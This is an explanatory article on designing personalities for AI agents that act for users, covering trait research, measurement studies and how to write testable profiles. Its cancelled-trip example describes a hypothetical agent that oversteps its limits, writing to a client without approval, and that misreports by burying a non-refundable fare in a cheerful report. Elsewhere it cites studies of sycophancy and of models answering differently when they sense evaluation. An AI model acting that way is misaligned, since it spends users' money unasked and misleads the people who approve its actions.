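# Designing personality traits for AI agents that act on users' behalf

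## What it means to give an acting agent a personality

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment card, whereas a chatbot only replies. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An agent's user is the person it acts for. Its operator is whoever sets it up and runs it, who may be the user, an employer or a company selling a service. A third party is anyone else affected by the agent's actions, such as a person who receives an email from it.

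Designers give these agents personalities by choosing a name, a tone of voice, how warm the agent is, and how readily it takes the initiative. Some of these traits describe only how the agent speaks, while others influence what it does with the user's inbox and payment card. A designer may not be able to choose how the agent speaks without also changing how it acts.

### From a language model to an agent

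A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, so it can't book anything on its own. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in ordinary software, often called a harness. The software assembles a text that starts with the system prompt, which describes the model's identity and how it should behave, followed by descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then continues this text. If the continuation is a message, the software shows it to the user. The continuation can also be a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that requests an action, such as a search for flights to Oslo tomorrow. In that case, the software runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final report or a question for the user. Memory is also text. The software saves notes on preferences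 and past tasks, and copies the relevant ones back in when a new task begins.

The same model, working from the same text, writes the sentences that the user reads and makes the tool calls that spend the user's money. A personality instruction in the system prompt, such as a request for a breezy tone, is therefore still present when the model picks its next action.

Muse is a consumer product built this way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser and a memory. It can fill out forms, book travel and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It pays with a one-time card number to keep the user's real one hidden. It asks the user before sending an email or buying something. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything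 Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel also distinguishes permission to read from permission to write, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

Personality is therefore only one of several sources of an agent's behaviour. For example, Meta built Muse to pause before a purchase, so the pause is not evidence of a cautious temperament.

### Traits and the words around them

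*Conversational Agents with Personality* (Völkel, 2022) defines human personality as a set of enduring dispositions, or traits, that show in distinctive patterns of behaviour, emotion and cognition. People cannot observe traits directly, so they infer them from cues such as word choice or loudness within seconds of meeting someone.

The standard model of human personality is the Big Five. It rests on the assumption that differences between people leave their mark in the vocabulary, so that psychologists can start from the words people use to describe one another and look for the ones that go together. Five broad dimensions came out of this work:

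- Openness is receptiveness to ideas, feelings and aesthetic experience.
- Conscientiousness covers orderliness, duty, self-discipline and deliberation.
- Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness, energy and a taste for excitement.
- Agreeableness covers trust, altruism, modesty and compliance.
- Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, anger, low mood and impulsiveness.

Each dimension is a scale, and most people sit somewhere near the middle of it.

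Designers have applied the Big Five personality model to software, but it fits only loosely. Völkel built chatbots with three levels of agreeableness and three of extraversion, using verbal cues from research on human speech. The cues worked for agreeableness but failed to give an impression of low extraversion. Völkel then derived personality dimensions for voice assistants from scratch, as psychologists had done for people, and found ten that do not correspond to the Big Five, including "confrontational" and "social-entertaining".

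A workable definition of a trait for an agent leaves out emotions. A trait is a tendency that recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent from another, so an agent that has haggled over one hotel price has not yet shown a trait. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar definition as a series of tests. The study started with 318 measurable features of agents' behaviour. Of these, 179 were reproducible when the same model repeated a task, and 118 of those also held across different types of task. Only 79, about a quarter of the original features, also distinguished one model from another.

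The terms "persona", "character" and "personality profile" are related to "trait" but differ from it. A persona is a role that a model is told to play, usually with a name and a voice, such as "Max", a chatty travel concierge. Character means the values and dispositions that a developer trains into the model, which persist under different personas. If the model refuses to lie to an airline both as Max and as a curt office clerk, the refusal is part of its character. A personality profile is a description, in words or numbers, of the traits an agent is meant to show, such as "brief, dry, quick to admit doubt" or "extraversion: 2 out of 5". In the open-source agent software OpenClaw, the profile is a plain-text file named SOUL.md. An agent may not show the traits its profile describes.

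### Manner and conduct

Manner is how an agent speaks and appears: its tone, humour, face, voice and the length of its replies. Conduct is what it does, including when it asks and when it stops. The messages "You're all set, window seat and everything!" and "Rebooked. Seat 14A." differ in manner. Conduct includes whether the agent asked before buying the seat.

Companies sometimes describe personality as purely a matter of style. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* defines it as the style and tone of ChatGPT's replies, and says that changing it affects neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows. Users choose from a menu that includes Professional, Friendly, Candid and Cynical. In one example, the choice seems to change only the style of the answer. Asked whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient version says yes and gives three sentences of biology. The Cynical version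 gives much the same biology and adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive.

The distinction between manner and conduct is less clear for other options on the same menu. Friendly includes an occasional clarifying question, and Candid includes clear warnings about risks and gaps. In a chat these are more or less features of style, because a clarifying question takes the user a few seconds. In an agent with tools they become part of its conduct, because asking a question means deciding to wait, and a warning about risk may determine whether a purchase goes ahead.

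Zargham, Dubiel and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI Personalities*, also dispute the "only manner" view. They call it a misconception that an agent's presentation is superficial, and cite studies in which the choice of persona affected users' trust, their liking for the agent and their intention to adopt it. This evidence concerns users' responses and doesn't show whether the agent itself acts differently. The 79 surviving features in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* are slightly more relevant. Of these, 48 are linguistic and 31 functional, so models evidently have stable differences of both kinds, but the counts can't show whether a change in one kind brings a change in the other.

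### From polite computers to Jolly

Software with a personality dates to the 1960s, when the chatbot ELIZA played a psychotherapist. The theory came in the 1990s, largely from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University. Their experiments suggested that people apply social rules to machines even while denying that machines deserve it. Researchers call this the Computers Are Social Actors paradigm. In its best-known experiment, published in 1994, a desktop computer tutored students and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on that same computer gave it higher ratings than students who rated it on an identical machine in another room, much as people are kinder when they evaluate a colleague face to face.

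A follow-up dealt with personality directly. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, sorted 48 people into dominant and submissive types and gave each a computer of one type or the other for a problem-solving task. The dominant computer made assertions, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, expressed low confidence and went second. The information they conveyed was the same. Participants recognised the intended personality, and those whose computer matched their own type rated it as more competent and were also more satisfied with their own performance. No artificial intelligence was involved, only scripted text. (The researchers described the difference as one of communication style alone. Always going first is arguably already a bit of conduct.)

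Reeves and Nass held that such reactions are automatic and universal because human brains evolved when only humans behaved socially. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, casts doubt on that claim by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 people. The original, with about ten people in each group, had found average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Heyselaar found 5.7 on both. Heyselaar favours the explanation that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them, but concedes that people may now assume all computers share data and may have been polite to both.

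This probably doesn't matter much for agents yet. The experiment deliberately used a machine with almost no social cues, one that referred to itself as "this computer". *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* explains that, on Reeves and Nass's theory, interactivity, language and a role that humans traditionally fill are enough to set off a social response. A personal agent has all three. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the paradigm as a useful basis for studying politeness between people and language models. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the classic experiments typically involved single sessions with fixed-rule machines that kept no memory of the user, which is a better reason for caution. Those experiments from the 1990s can't settle how people will treat an agent that has handled their mail for six months.

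Commercial products followed the theory with mixed success. Microsoft added Clippy, an animated paperclip, to its Office programs starting with the 1997 version, and many users found it more annoying than helpful. Teams of writers worked for years on the personalities of the 2010s voice assistants, including Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Google's team wanted its Assistant to come across as a "hipster librarian". Each assistant had the same personality for every customer. In her thesis, Völkel objects to this uniformity and also stresses that designers cannot leave personality out, because users attribute one to a conversational agent whether or not its designer intended it.

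The agents of 2026 bring back the mascot and let users adjust it. Meta introduced Muse on September 8, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicates. Jolly, a fuzzy mascot with rosy cheeks, came later. On September 29 OpenAI followed with dots, agents with optional cartoon characters that wear berets, bow ties or glasses. Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, quotes a critic who considers the mascots pure marketing. OpenAI also gives a practical reason, which is that names and looks help people tell several agents apart in a shared workspace. Unlike Clippy, which could offer help with a letter but not send it, Jolly represents an agent with the access to act for its user.

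### What delegation adds

A chatbot's personality traits affect its answers, which a person reads before anything happens. If an over-confident chatbot recommends a bad flight, the user can ignore the recommendation, but an over-confident agent can buy the ticket. An agent's traits can also affect whether it sends a message or changes a stranger's schedule before anyone has reviewed the decision.

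How much an agent can do unseen depends on its permissions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users set a dot's permissions by naming a goal, linking the relevant apps and choosing which steps it may take alone. The dot keeps working within those limits between conversations. OpenAI also calls dots "an extension of you", a phrase from the launch that Fried (2026) repeats in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*. If so, third parties will see the agent's traits as partly the user's own, and will treat a curt email from the agent as one from the user's office.

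People seem to judge behaviour on someone else's behalf by its own standards. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 participants in all, on how people think a language model should behave when it plays standard economic games for someone. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants disliked offers by the model that were unfair to the person it represented. They also disliked unreasonable offers that were generous to the other human, and found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer when it came from a model than when it came from a person. Games with small stakes differ greatly from tasks such as managing an inbox, but the result is a reason for caution about simply making an agent more agreeable, since the agent may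 be generous with its user's money.

### A cancelled trip

Suppose an agent has access to its user's inbox, calendar and payment card. An airline emails that tomorrow's flight is cancelled. The calendar shows a client meeting at the destination. The agent finds one seat on another flight that would arrive in time, but the fare is non-refundable and expires in ten minutes. The user is not answering messages.

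A cautious agent sends the user the details and asks for a decision before buying anything. While it waits, it may look for a refundable fare or check whether the airline will rebook for free. If the user takes fifteen minutes to check their phone, the seat is gone and they may miss the meeting.

When a user might travel to a meeting, a bold agent buys the seat in the first minute and tells the user afterwards. This serves the user very well if they would have bought it too, but wastes the money if they were hoping for an excuse to hold the meeting by video.

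The eager-to-please agent is harder to predict because it favours whatever seems most likely to please the user at that moment. It may well buy the seat, add an upgrade because the user once complained about legroom, and write to the client, a third party, to apologise and promise, without the user's approval, that the user will be there. Its cheerful report puts "non-refundable" near the end.

None of these agents is right in every case, because the best action depends on facts about the user that the inbox may not contain. Any of them could also speak in any voice, so manner and conduct are so far easy to separate. The bold agent might report its purchase in serious, formal prose, and the cautious one might ask its question with a joke.

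Under a rule like Muse's, the agent must get approval before it buys anything or sends an email. This stops the bold agent from spending money by itself and the eager one from writing to the client unasked. But each agent still writes its own approval requests, so its personality can influence what the user approves. One request might give the price, the refund terms and the chance of a free rebooking with the airline, while another might read "Found you the perfect seat, tap to confirm!" A user stepping out of a meeting with four minutes left may well approve the second.

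## Whether an agent has traits: what it says and what it does

The agent in the cancelled-trip example was called cautious because it asked once, before buying the seat. For caution to be one of its traits, it would also have to ask more often than other agents do, and about software subscriptions as well as flights. Pauses that the surrounding software imposes, like Muse's, don't count as evidence of the trait.

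An agent can be cautious without describing itself that way, but researchers have relied mostly on self-description because asking a model about its personality is quick and easy.

### Four kinds of evidence

Personality psychologists sort their evidence into four kinds, each with a counterpart for agents: what people say about themselves, what they do, the record they leave, and what others say about them.

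Self-report usually means a questionnaire. A researcher asks the model how strongly it agrees with statements such as "I am talkative" or "I worry a lot", then adds up the answers. The score measures how the model describes itself. Researchers can only tell whether the score predicts the model's behaviour by comparing the two.

Reports by others are ratings of an agent's replies, made by people or, for less money, by a second language model. They show how the agent comes across, at least in the conversations the raters have seen. Model judges also have biases that people only partly share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), both kinds of rater judged how much unrequested material each tested model added to its replies. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of words per reply, where 0 means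 no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87, so they came close to simply measuring length.

Human behaviour is hard to observe because people are expensive to follow around and may act differently when they know someone is watching. Agents are much easier to observe because a log of a run, called a trajectory, can hold every message, tool call and result.

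An agent's life outcomes would be things like completed bookings, refunds and complaints. Users probably care most about these outcomes, but they are poor evidence of a trait because they also depend on the difficulty of the task, the available tools and the user's instructions.

### Traits counted from trajectories

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, looks for traits in trajectories alone. Its researchers collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks covering 12 types of task, including customer-service dialogue, web browsing, office work and software engineering. They discarded trajectories that were too short or came from an unidentifiable harness, and kept only models that had worked on at least two types of task. They then sampled at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task type and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories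 from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

The researchers turned each trajectory into 318 numbers, the candidate features. Of these, 211 are functional features, which record things like how much of a run was planning or how often reasoning followed execution. They are based on labels from GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that picked out short quotes from every step of every run and labelled each as one of ten kinds of activity, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The other 107 are linguistic features from LIWC-22, a program that counts words by category, such as polite words and negations.

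A model can seem inclined to plan only because its harness requires a plan at every step. To remove such effects, the researchers treated each value as the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the task, harness and model, and a remainder for the individual run. They then subtracted the estimated task and harness effects.

Each feature then had to pass three tests, and only 79 passed all of them. The first test was for stability. The researchers randomly split each model's runs on a type of task into two halves and checked whether the halves' averages agreed. They required a reliability of 0.7 after the standard correction for halving the data, 2r/(1 + r), which corresponds to a raw correlation r of about 0.54. This removed features that depended on a few odd runs.

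The researchers next required traits to be consistent across tasks. If one model plans more than another when writing software, it should also plan more when browsing the web. The average correlation between types of task had to be at least 0.3. They set this low bar because human behaviour rarely correlates more strongly across situations.

The last test was whether a feature distinguishes models from one another. The researchers measured this with the intra-class correlation, or ICC:

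ICC = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance within models)

Suppose three agents each do a task three times, and we count the questions they ask the user. Agent A asks 2, 4 and 6 questions, agent B asks 4, 6 and 8, and agent C asks 6, 8 and 10. The variance within each agent is 4. The agents' averages are 4, 6 and 8, which also have a variance of 4. Some of that is due to chance, because averaging three runs leaves a third of the within-agent variance, or 1.33. Subtracting this gives a between-agent variance of 2.67. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 2.67 ÷ (2.67 + 4) = 0.40, so 40% of the variation comes from differences between agents.

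The researchers kept features with an ICC of at least 0.10. The share of planning in a run scored 0.24, and the highest score was 0.49, for words like "we". Even for features that count as traits, most of the remaining variation is between runs of the same model. A trait word therefore describes an agent's average behavior but is a weak guide to what it will do on one occasion, which is a limitation for a user whose only available fare is non-refundable.

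Many of the 79 features rise and fall together. The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated measures, to reduce the 31 functional features to two factors and the 48 linguistic features to four. They named the factors afterwards.

| Factor | Type | What a high-scoring model does | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Functional | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
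| Deliberate | Functional | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Linguistic | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Linguistic | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
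| Energetic | Linguistic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Linguistic | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most others are near the average |

Some of the six factors have misleading names. A model counts as "responsible" if it writes politely and as if working alongside the reader, so it could score high and still spend the user's money without asking. None of the factors measures whether an agent asks permission, which is how the cautious agent differed from the bold one.

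The traits "planful" and "deliberate" are closer to describing what an agent does, but they also depend partly on what it writes. GPT-OSS-120B labelled quotes from the agent's text, including its written reasoning, so an agent that planned without writing the plan down would score low on "planful".

The labels are also unreliable. The researchers compared them with a human annotator's labels on 56 steps, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.30 overall, but only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the two activities the functional factors mainly depend on. Still, both functional factors were almost unchanged when the researchers repeated the analysis with each type of task left out in turn. Random labelling would be unlikely to produce that, although a consistent bias might. The linguistic factors are based on word counts, so they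 don't have this labelling problem, but absolutist, the smallest of them, was less stable.

Planful is the only factor that correlates with task success (r = 0.38). Newer models tend to be more planful (r = 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" (r = −0.68). The researchers suspect that training for agent work rewards terse, plan-driven execution over conversation. If so, training aimed at the models' conduct has also changed their manner, but correlations with release date can't establish this.

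### The gap between self-description and behaviour

The study also compared its factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Four factors have obvious counterparts in the Big Five. Planful and deliberate should correspond to conscientiousness, "responsible" to agreeableness, and energetic to extraversion.

Models' descriptions of their own personalities hardly match how they write. The correlation between a factor and a Big Five dimension had an average size of 0.11 across all pairings. Between extraversion and energetic it was 0.07, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero more than half the time. The largest correlation among the matched pairs, 0.20, ran in the wrong direction, so if anything, models that described themselves as more agreeable wrote less politely.

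A year earlier, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap with their own tasks in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tests adapted from psychology. In a test of risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards added points and bad ones subtracted them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion attached. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

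Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to the user's opinion about as often as before. This result varied somewhat with the wording of the persona. In a companion test, giving the models a persona with strong self-control did not reliably change how much risk they took. A designer who checked either persona with a questionnaire would have concluded that it worked.

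This result has some limits. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in text before answering. The largest Qwen model also did much better than the rest, with 82% of its links in the human direction. It is also not obvious that a model's traits should line up with its behaviour in the way a person's do. The Big Five came from words used to describe people, so the questionnaires may cover the wrong things for models.

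Contreras tested that explanation by writing a questionnaire for language models. Its 300 items cover habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and fell into five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts, had three model judges rate them all, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. The people and the model judges agreed much better, at 0.51, so the replies did differ in ways that raters could observe.

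Guardedness is the most informative example for an agent with a payment card. Human raters judged it more reliably than any other trait, yet their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it well above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

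People don't always act as they describe themselves either, so in *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same questionnaire and the same 11 decision tasks. They scored the questionnaire and the tasks on a five-point scale and measured the gap as the average squared difference between the two sets of scores. The gap was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models, reaching 2.17. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because the smallest came from a tiny Qwen model whose scores mostly stayed near the middle of the scale, whether it was answering questions or making decisions.

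### The case against trait talk

These results support a broader objection to describing agents in terms of traits at all. It goes roughly as follows:

- When a model fills in a questionnaire, it imitates the way such questions are usually answered, so its answers are not evidence of a disposition.
- The situation explains far more of a model's behaviour than its assigned persona does.
- A trait word is useful only if it predicts behaviour across situations.
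- Therefore, calling an agent "cautious" or "bold" misleads the people who rely on it.

There is good evidence that the questionnaires are flawed. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) showed that models' answers depend on the order of the options, which should make no difference to someone reporting a stable trait. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found that the structure behind the answers was largely arbitrary and very different from the human one. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites experiments in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. Imitation would explain all these results, although the experiments don't observe it directly. It would also explain why the answers in Contreras's study were so consistent, since a model can imitate a helpful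 assistant the same way every time.

But this objection applies only to models' descriptions of themselves. The six factors in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* do not come from questionnaires. Even if every model's self-description were imitation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still state its plans more often than GPT-5.1.

The claim about situations rests on an experiment in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026), which used three text games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. In each game, the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as "methodical" and "hands-on". For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. Agents talked most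 in the medical story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the crime story. In the medical and crime stories, the favoured action was associated with lower success in two of the three models.

The ratio depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Their personas were short descriptions of learning styles, and stronger ones might have explained more. For example, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, kept a set of medical cases fixed and found that the persona of the agent chairing the discussion affected decisions more than changing the model did. In the games, personas also made a large difference within a single story, but not the same difference from one story to the next.

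An assigned persona is different from a trait of the underlying model. Wang and colleagues compared stories with personas, so a weak persona effect does not show that models lack tendencies of their own. Models differ on the 79 behavioural features, and these differences persist from one type of task to another after adjusting for each task's average effect.

The remaining demand is that traits predict behaviour across situations. An agent can meet it without acting the same way everywhere, just as people do. A sociable person, for example, talks less in a library than at a party. *Wrapping It Up*, part of a W. W. Norton textbook on personality, explains that traits show up in relative consistency, meaning that the differences between people persist even as everyone adapts to the situation. Likewise, an agent can ask fewer questions about a train ticket than about a flight and still ask more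 than other agents about both.

Correlations between trait and behaviour are also low in humans. Critics of personality psychology have long argued that they seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40, a claim that W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* traces to 1968. Psychologists kept the concept of traits, replying that correlations of this size are more useful than they look and that many famous effects of situations are no larger.

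This comparison supports trait words more than questionnaires, because a correlation of 0.07 or 0.09 is still well below 0.30. *Self report and behavioral measures* (2020) points out that behavioural tasks for humans tend to be unreliable, which lowers their correlation with other measures. But Contreras corrected for unreliable measurement, and the correlations for four of the five traits stayed near zero. The sceptic is therefore right about questionnaires and has a fair point about vaguely worded personas, but has not shown that agents lack traits.

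### Testing a profile by its effects

A designer should therefore test a personality profile by what the agent does. If the travel agent's profile includes the word "cautious", asking the agent whether it is careful with money is almost useless as a test, since it may well say yes and buy the seat anyway.

A better test translates the trait into behavior the designer can count, such as whether the agent asks before making a non-refundable purchase. The designer then runs the agent several times on each of several kinds of purchase, with and without the profile. The software should simulate the purchases, and it should not force the agent to ask during the test, because forced questions would hide the trait. Suppose the agent asks in 12 of 30 runs without the profile and in 27 of 30 with it, but nearly all the extra questions concern flights. The profile seems to have made the agent cautious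 about flights, and the designer should not expect the agent to be as careful with a software subscription.

Wording affects how well a trait carries over. Wang and colleagues took a persona that preferred to learn through "conversation" and "discussion" and rewrote it in abstract terms, such as "dialogic sense-making". The meaning stayed much the same, but the persona's consistency across the three stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A profile that names an action, such as asking before buying, is therefore more likely to work than one that uses an adjective. It still doesn't guarantee the behavior, because the story influenced even agents with explicit orders to spend at least 60% of their actions on one activity.

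Bringing up the profile again just before a decision may also help. Yang and colleagues had models list their traits, identify which ones the situation involved and plan a matching action before choosing. This reduced the average gap between the models' questionnaire answers and their decisions by 21%, though each condition was run only once. In a comparison on seven models, simply reminding the models of their persona produced most of the same improvement.

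Counting works for actions like purchases, but some traits, such as tact, need a judge. Model judges are convenient, but Contreras's results suggest that a designer shouldn't be too reassured when their ratings match what the agent says about itself. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is reason enough to have people rate at least a sample of what the agent did.

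## Writing a personality profile

The harness copies a personality profile into the system prompt, so the designer has to find words that change what the model does. An accurate description of the intended personality won't necessarily do that.

### From a trait to a testable line

Suppose the designer of the agent in the cancelled-trip example wants it to be conscientious. The quickest profile is a single line:

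> You are conscientious and take great care with the user's affairs.

A profile line that describes an agent as conscientious can fit two opposite actions, because conscientiousness includes both duty and deliberation. If an airline cancels the user's flight, an agent with a strong sense of duty might buy the last seat on another flight to get the user to a meeting, while a deliberate one might wait for the user's answer and lose the seat. The designer could not call either action a failure, so the line gives no way to test the agent's behavior in this case.

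Turning the trait into useful text takes five steps. The designer first picks the part of the trait that matters for the job. For example, an agent that books travel needs care with money and dates more than tidiness.

The second step is to set a level. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), a study of simulated people, uses five levels from "very low" to "very high" to guide descriptions of behaviour, such as drawing energy from conversation. A level means little until the designer describes the behaviour that goes with it. At a moderate level, the travel agent might look up a fare's refund terms. At a very high level, it might also look for a free rebooking and check the finished booking against the calendar.

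Third, the designer writes those behaviours down as things an observer could see in a log:

1. Before proposing a fare, look up its refund terms and find out whether the airline will rebook the user for free. Put both answers in the message.
2. Get the user's approval before paying for anything non-refundable. If the offer expires first, let it go and look for a refundable one.
3. After every booking, compare the date, airports and arrival time in the confirmation with the user's calendar, and report any mismatch at once.

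The second line is more specific than the word "conscientious" because the designer has decided that this user would rather lose a seat than money. Another designer, working for surgeons who fly to transplant operations, might decide the opposite and also call the result conscientious.

The fourth step is to add an example of what the agent might write: "One seat left, arrives 13:10. £420, no refund, offer ends 9:52. Still checking whether the airline will rebook you for free. Shall I buy it?" The example sets the tone and length, and it shows the price and refund terms coming before the question.

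The last step is to write a test for each line of the profile. The designer can check the log for the two look-ups, count the non-refundable purchases made without approval, and plant a wrong date in a simulated confirmation to see whether the agent reports it.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) used most of these steps for a chatbot that helped 135 people decide whether emails were phishing attempts. The trait was artificiality, or how robotic the chatbot seemed. Each prompt gave a level (high, moderate or low), lists of adjectives for each part of the trait, and a sample message. In the highly artificial sample, the chatbot said in German that it had recognised a human and was calculating its answer, which was "Hello". In the low one, it opened with a smiley and offered to look at the email together.

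The prompts changed only some of the traits they described. The average rating for machine-likeness was 4.06 for the highly artificial version and 2.88 for a chatbot with no personality text. The version with low artificiality scored 2.30, but its difference from the plain chatbot was just short of significant. The prompts also included a list of adjectives for monotony, but monotony ratings did not differ significantly between versions, possibly because every version had to work through the same fixed series of checks.

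The comparison with a plain chatbot matters because a profile may describe what the model already does. In another of their experiments, Dregger and colleagues had 172 people ask for film recommendations from chatbots with different kinds of humour. People rated the "serious" chatbot's sense of humour at 2.65 and the plain one's at 2.48, so the instruction to be serious had changed almost nothing. Asking for one trait can also produce another. The chatbot told to use self-deprecating humour scored 3.49 for that and 3.47 for friendly humour, which it had not been told to use.

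### Four formats

Designers write profiles in four main formats: adjectives, questionnaire statements, scores with rules attached, and free text.

The simplest way to write a profile is with adjectives, as in "You are organised and reliable", optionally with an intensity word such as "fairly" or "extremely". In *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared adjectives without intensity words to questionnaire statements. They used five language models to simulate each of 438 people who had filled in the BFI-2, a standard 60-item Big Five questionnaire. One set of prompts described the person as high or low in each trait, and another added adjectives such as "responsible" and "hardworking". The simulated people then rated themselves on a second questionnaire of 40 adjectives.

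With these prompts, four of the five models produced exaggerated personalities, with most scores at the very top of the scale and some at the very bottom. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest, gave moderate answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models respond more strongly to personality prompts, which makes crude descriptions less suitable for them. Their cut-off probably contributed to the result, because they labelled anyone above 2.5 on a five-point scale "high", and so gave a slightly disorganised person the same description as a very organised one.

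Questionnaire statements keep those differences of degree. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. One listed all 60 items with the person's numerical answers, such as "Is outgoing, sociable: 5", and the other turned each answer into a sentence, such as "I am very outgoing, sociable". The two versions worked equally well on the second questionnaire. With GPT-4o, the correlation between the person's original trait scores and the simulated answers was 0.91 for numbers and 0.90 for sentences, compared with 0.59 for high-or-low labels.

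The two versions gave different results when the simulated people had to make decisions. Huang and colleagues gave 276 students and their simulated counterparts five scenarios about risk, such as a large investment, and five everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend for cheating. They estimated how strongly each trait predicted the choices, on a scale where 0 means no link. Extraversion predicted risk-taking with a strength of 0.24 among the real students. Among the simulated ones, the strength was 0.65 to 0.81 with the sentence version, depending on the model, and 0.02 to 0.31 with the number version.

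In one model, GPT-4o, the number version reversed the link between conscientiousness and following rules. More conscientious students were more likely to stick to the rules in the moral dilemmas (0.21). GPT-4o showed the same tendency with sentences (0.57), but a slight opposite one with numbers (−0.13). Huang and colleagues suggest that a model given numbers must first translate them into words and then work out what the words imply for the choice, and that it can make mistakes at either step.

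In *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) tested agents only with questionnaires, which would have missed this problem. They built ten trading agents from templates containing Big Five scores, a backstory and a trading style, and found that the agents' questionnaire answers matched their templates fairly well. They did not test whether an agent with a cautious template traded cautiously.

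The sentence version also has weaknesses. It matched the students best on which traits mattered, but it made extraversion about three times as influential as it was in people. Its sixty sentences, on subjects such as poetry, moodiness and tidiness, would also take up a lot of space in a travel agent's prompt without covering tasks such as refunds. No profile in the study fully overrode the models' training. In the cheating dilemma, even with the sentence version, the four newer models favoured the rules by 2.6 to 4.3 points more than the students did on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues attribute this to safety training. They were trying to simulate research participants, though, and a travel agent doesn't need to make decisions as a student would.

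The Big Five itself may also be a poor basis for profiles. Dregger and colleagues had users rate their phishing chatbot on a short form of the BFI-2. On a working scale, ratings on items for the same trait should rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely they do, with 1 being perfect and 0.7 a common minimum. Extraversion scored 0.25 and no dimension scored above 0.53. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, but the result suggests that "extraversion: 4" may not correspond to anything users can recognise in a chatbot.

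The third format is a score with behavioural rules attached. The designer decides how an agent with that score should behave and writes the rules accordingly, so the score serves mostly as a label for comparing and adjusting profiles. Other prompts give scores without rules. For example, one template in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) describes a high scorer on each trait in a sentence, gives the agent's score, and leaves the model to infer how to behave.

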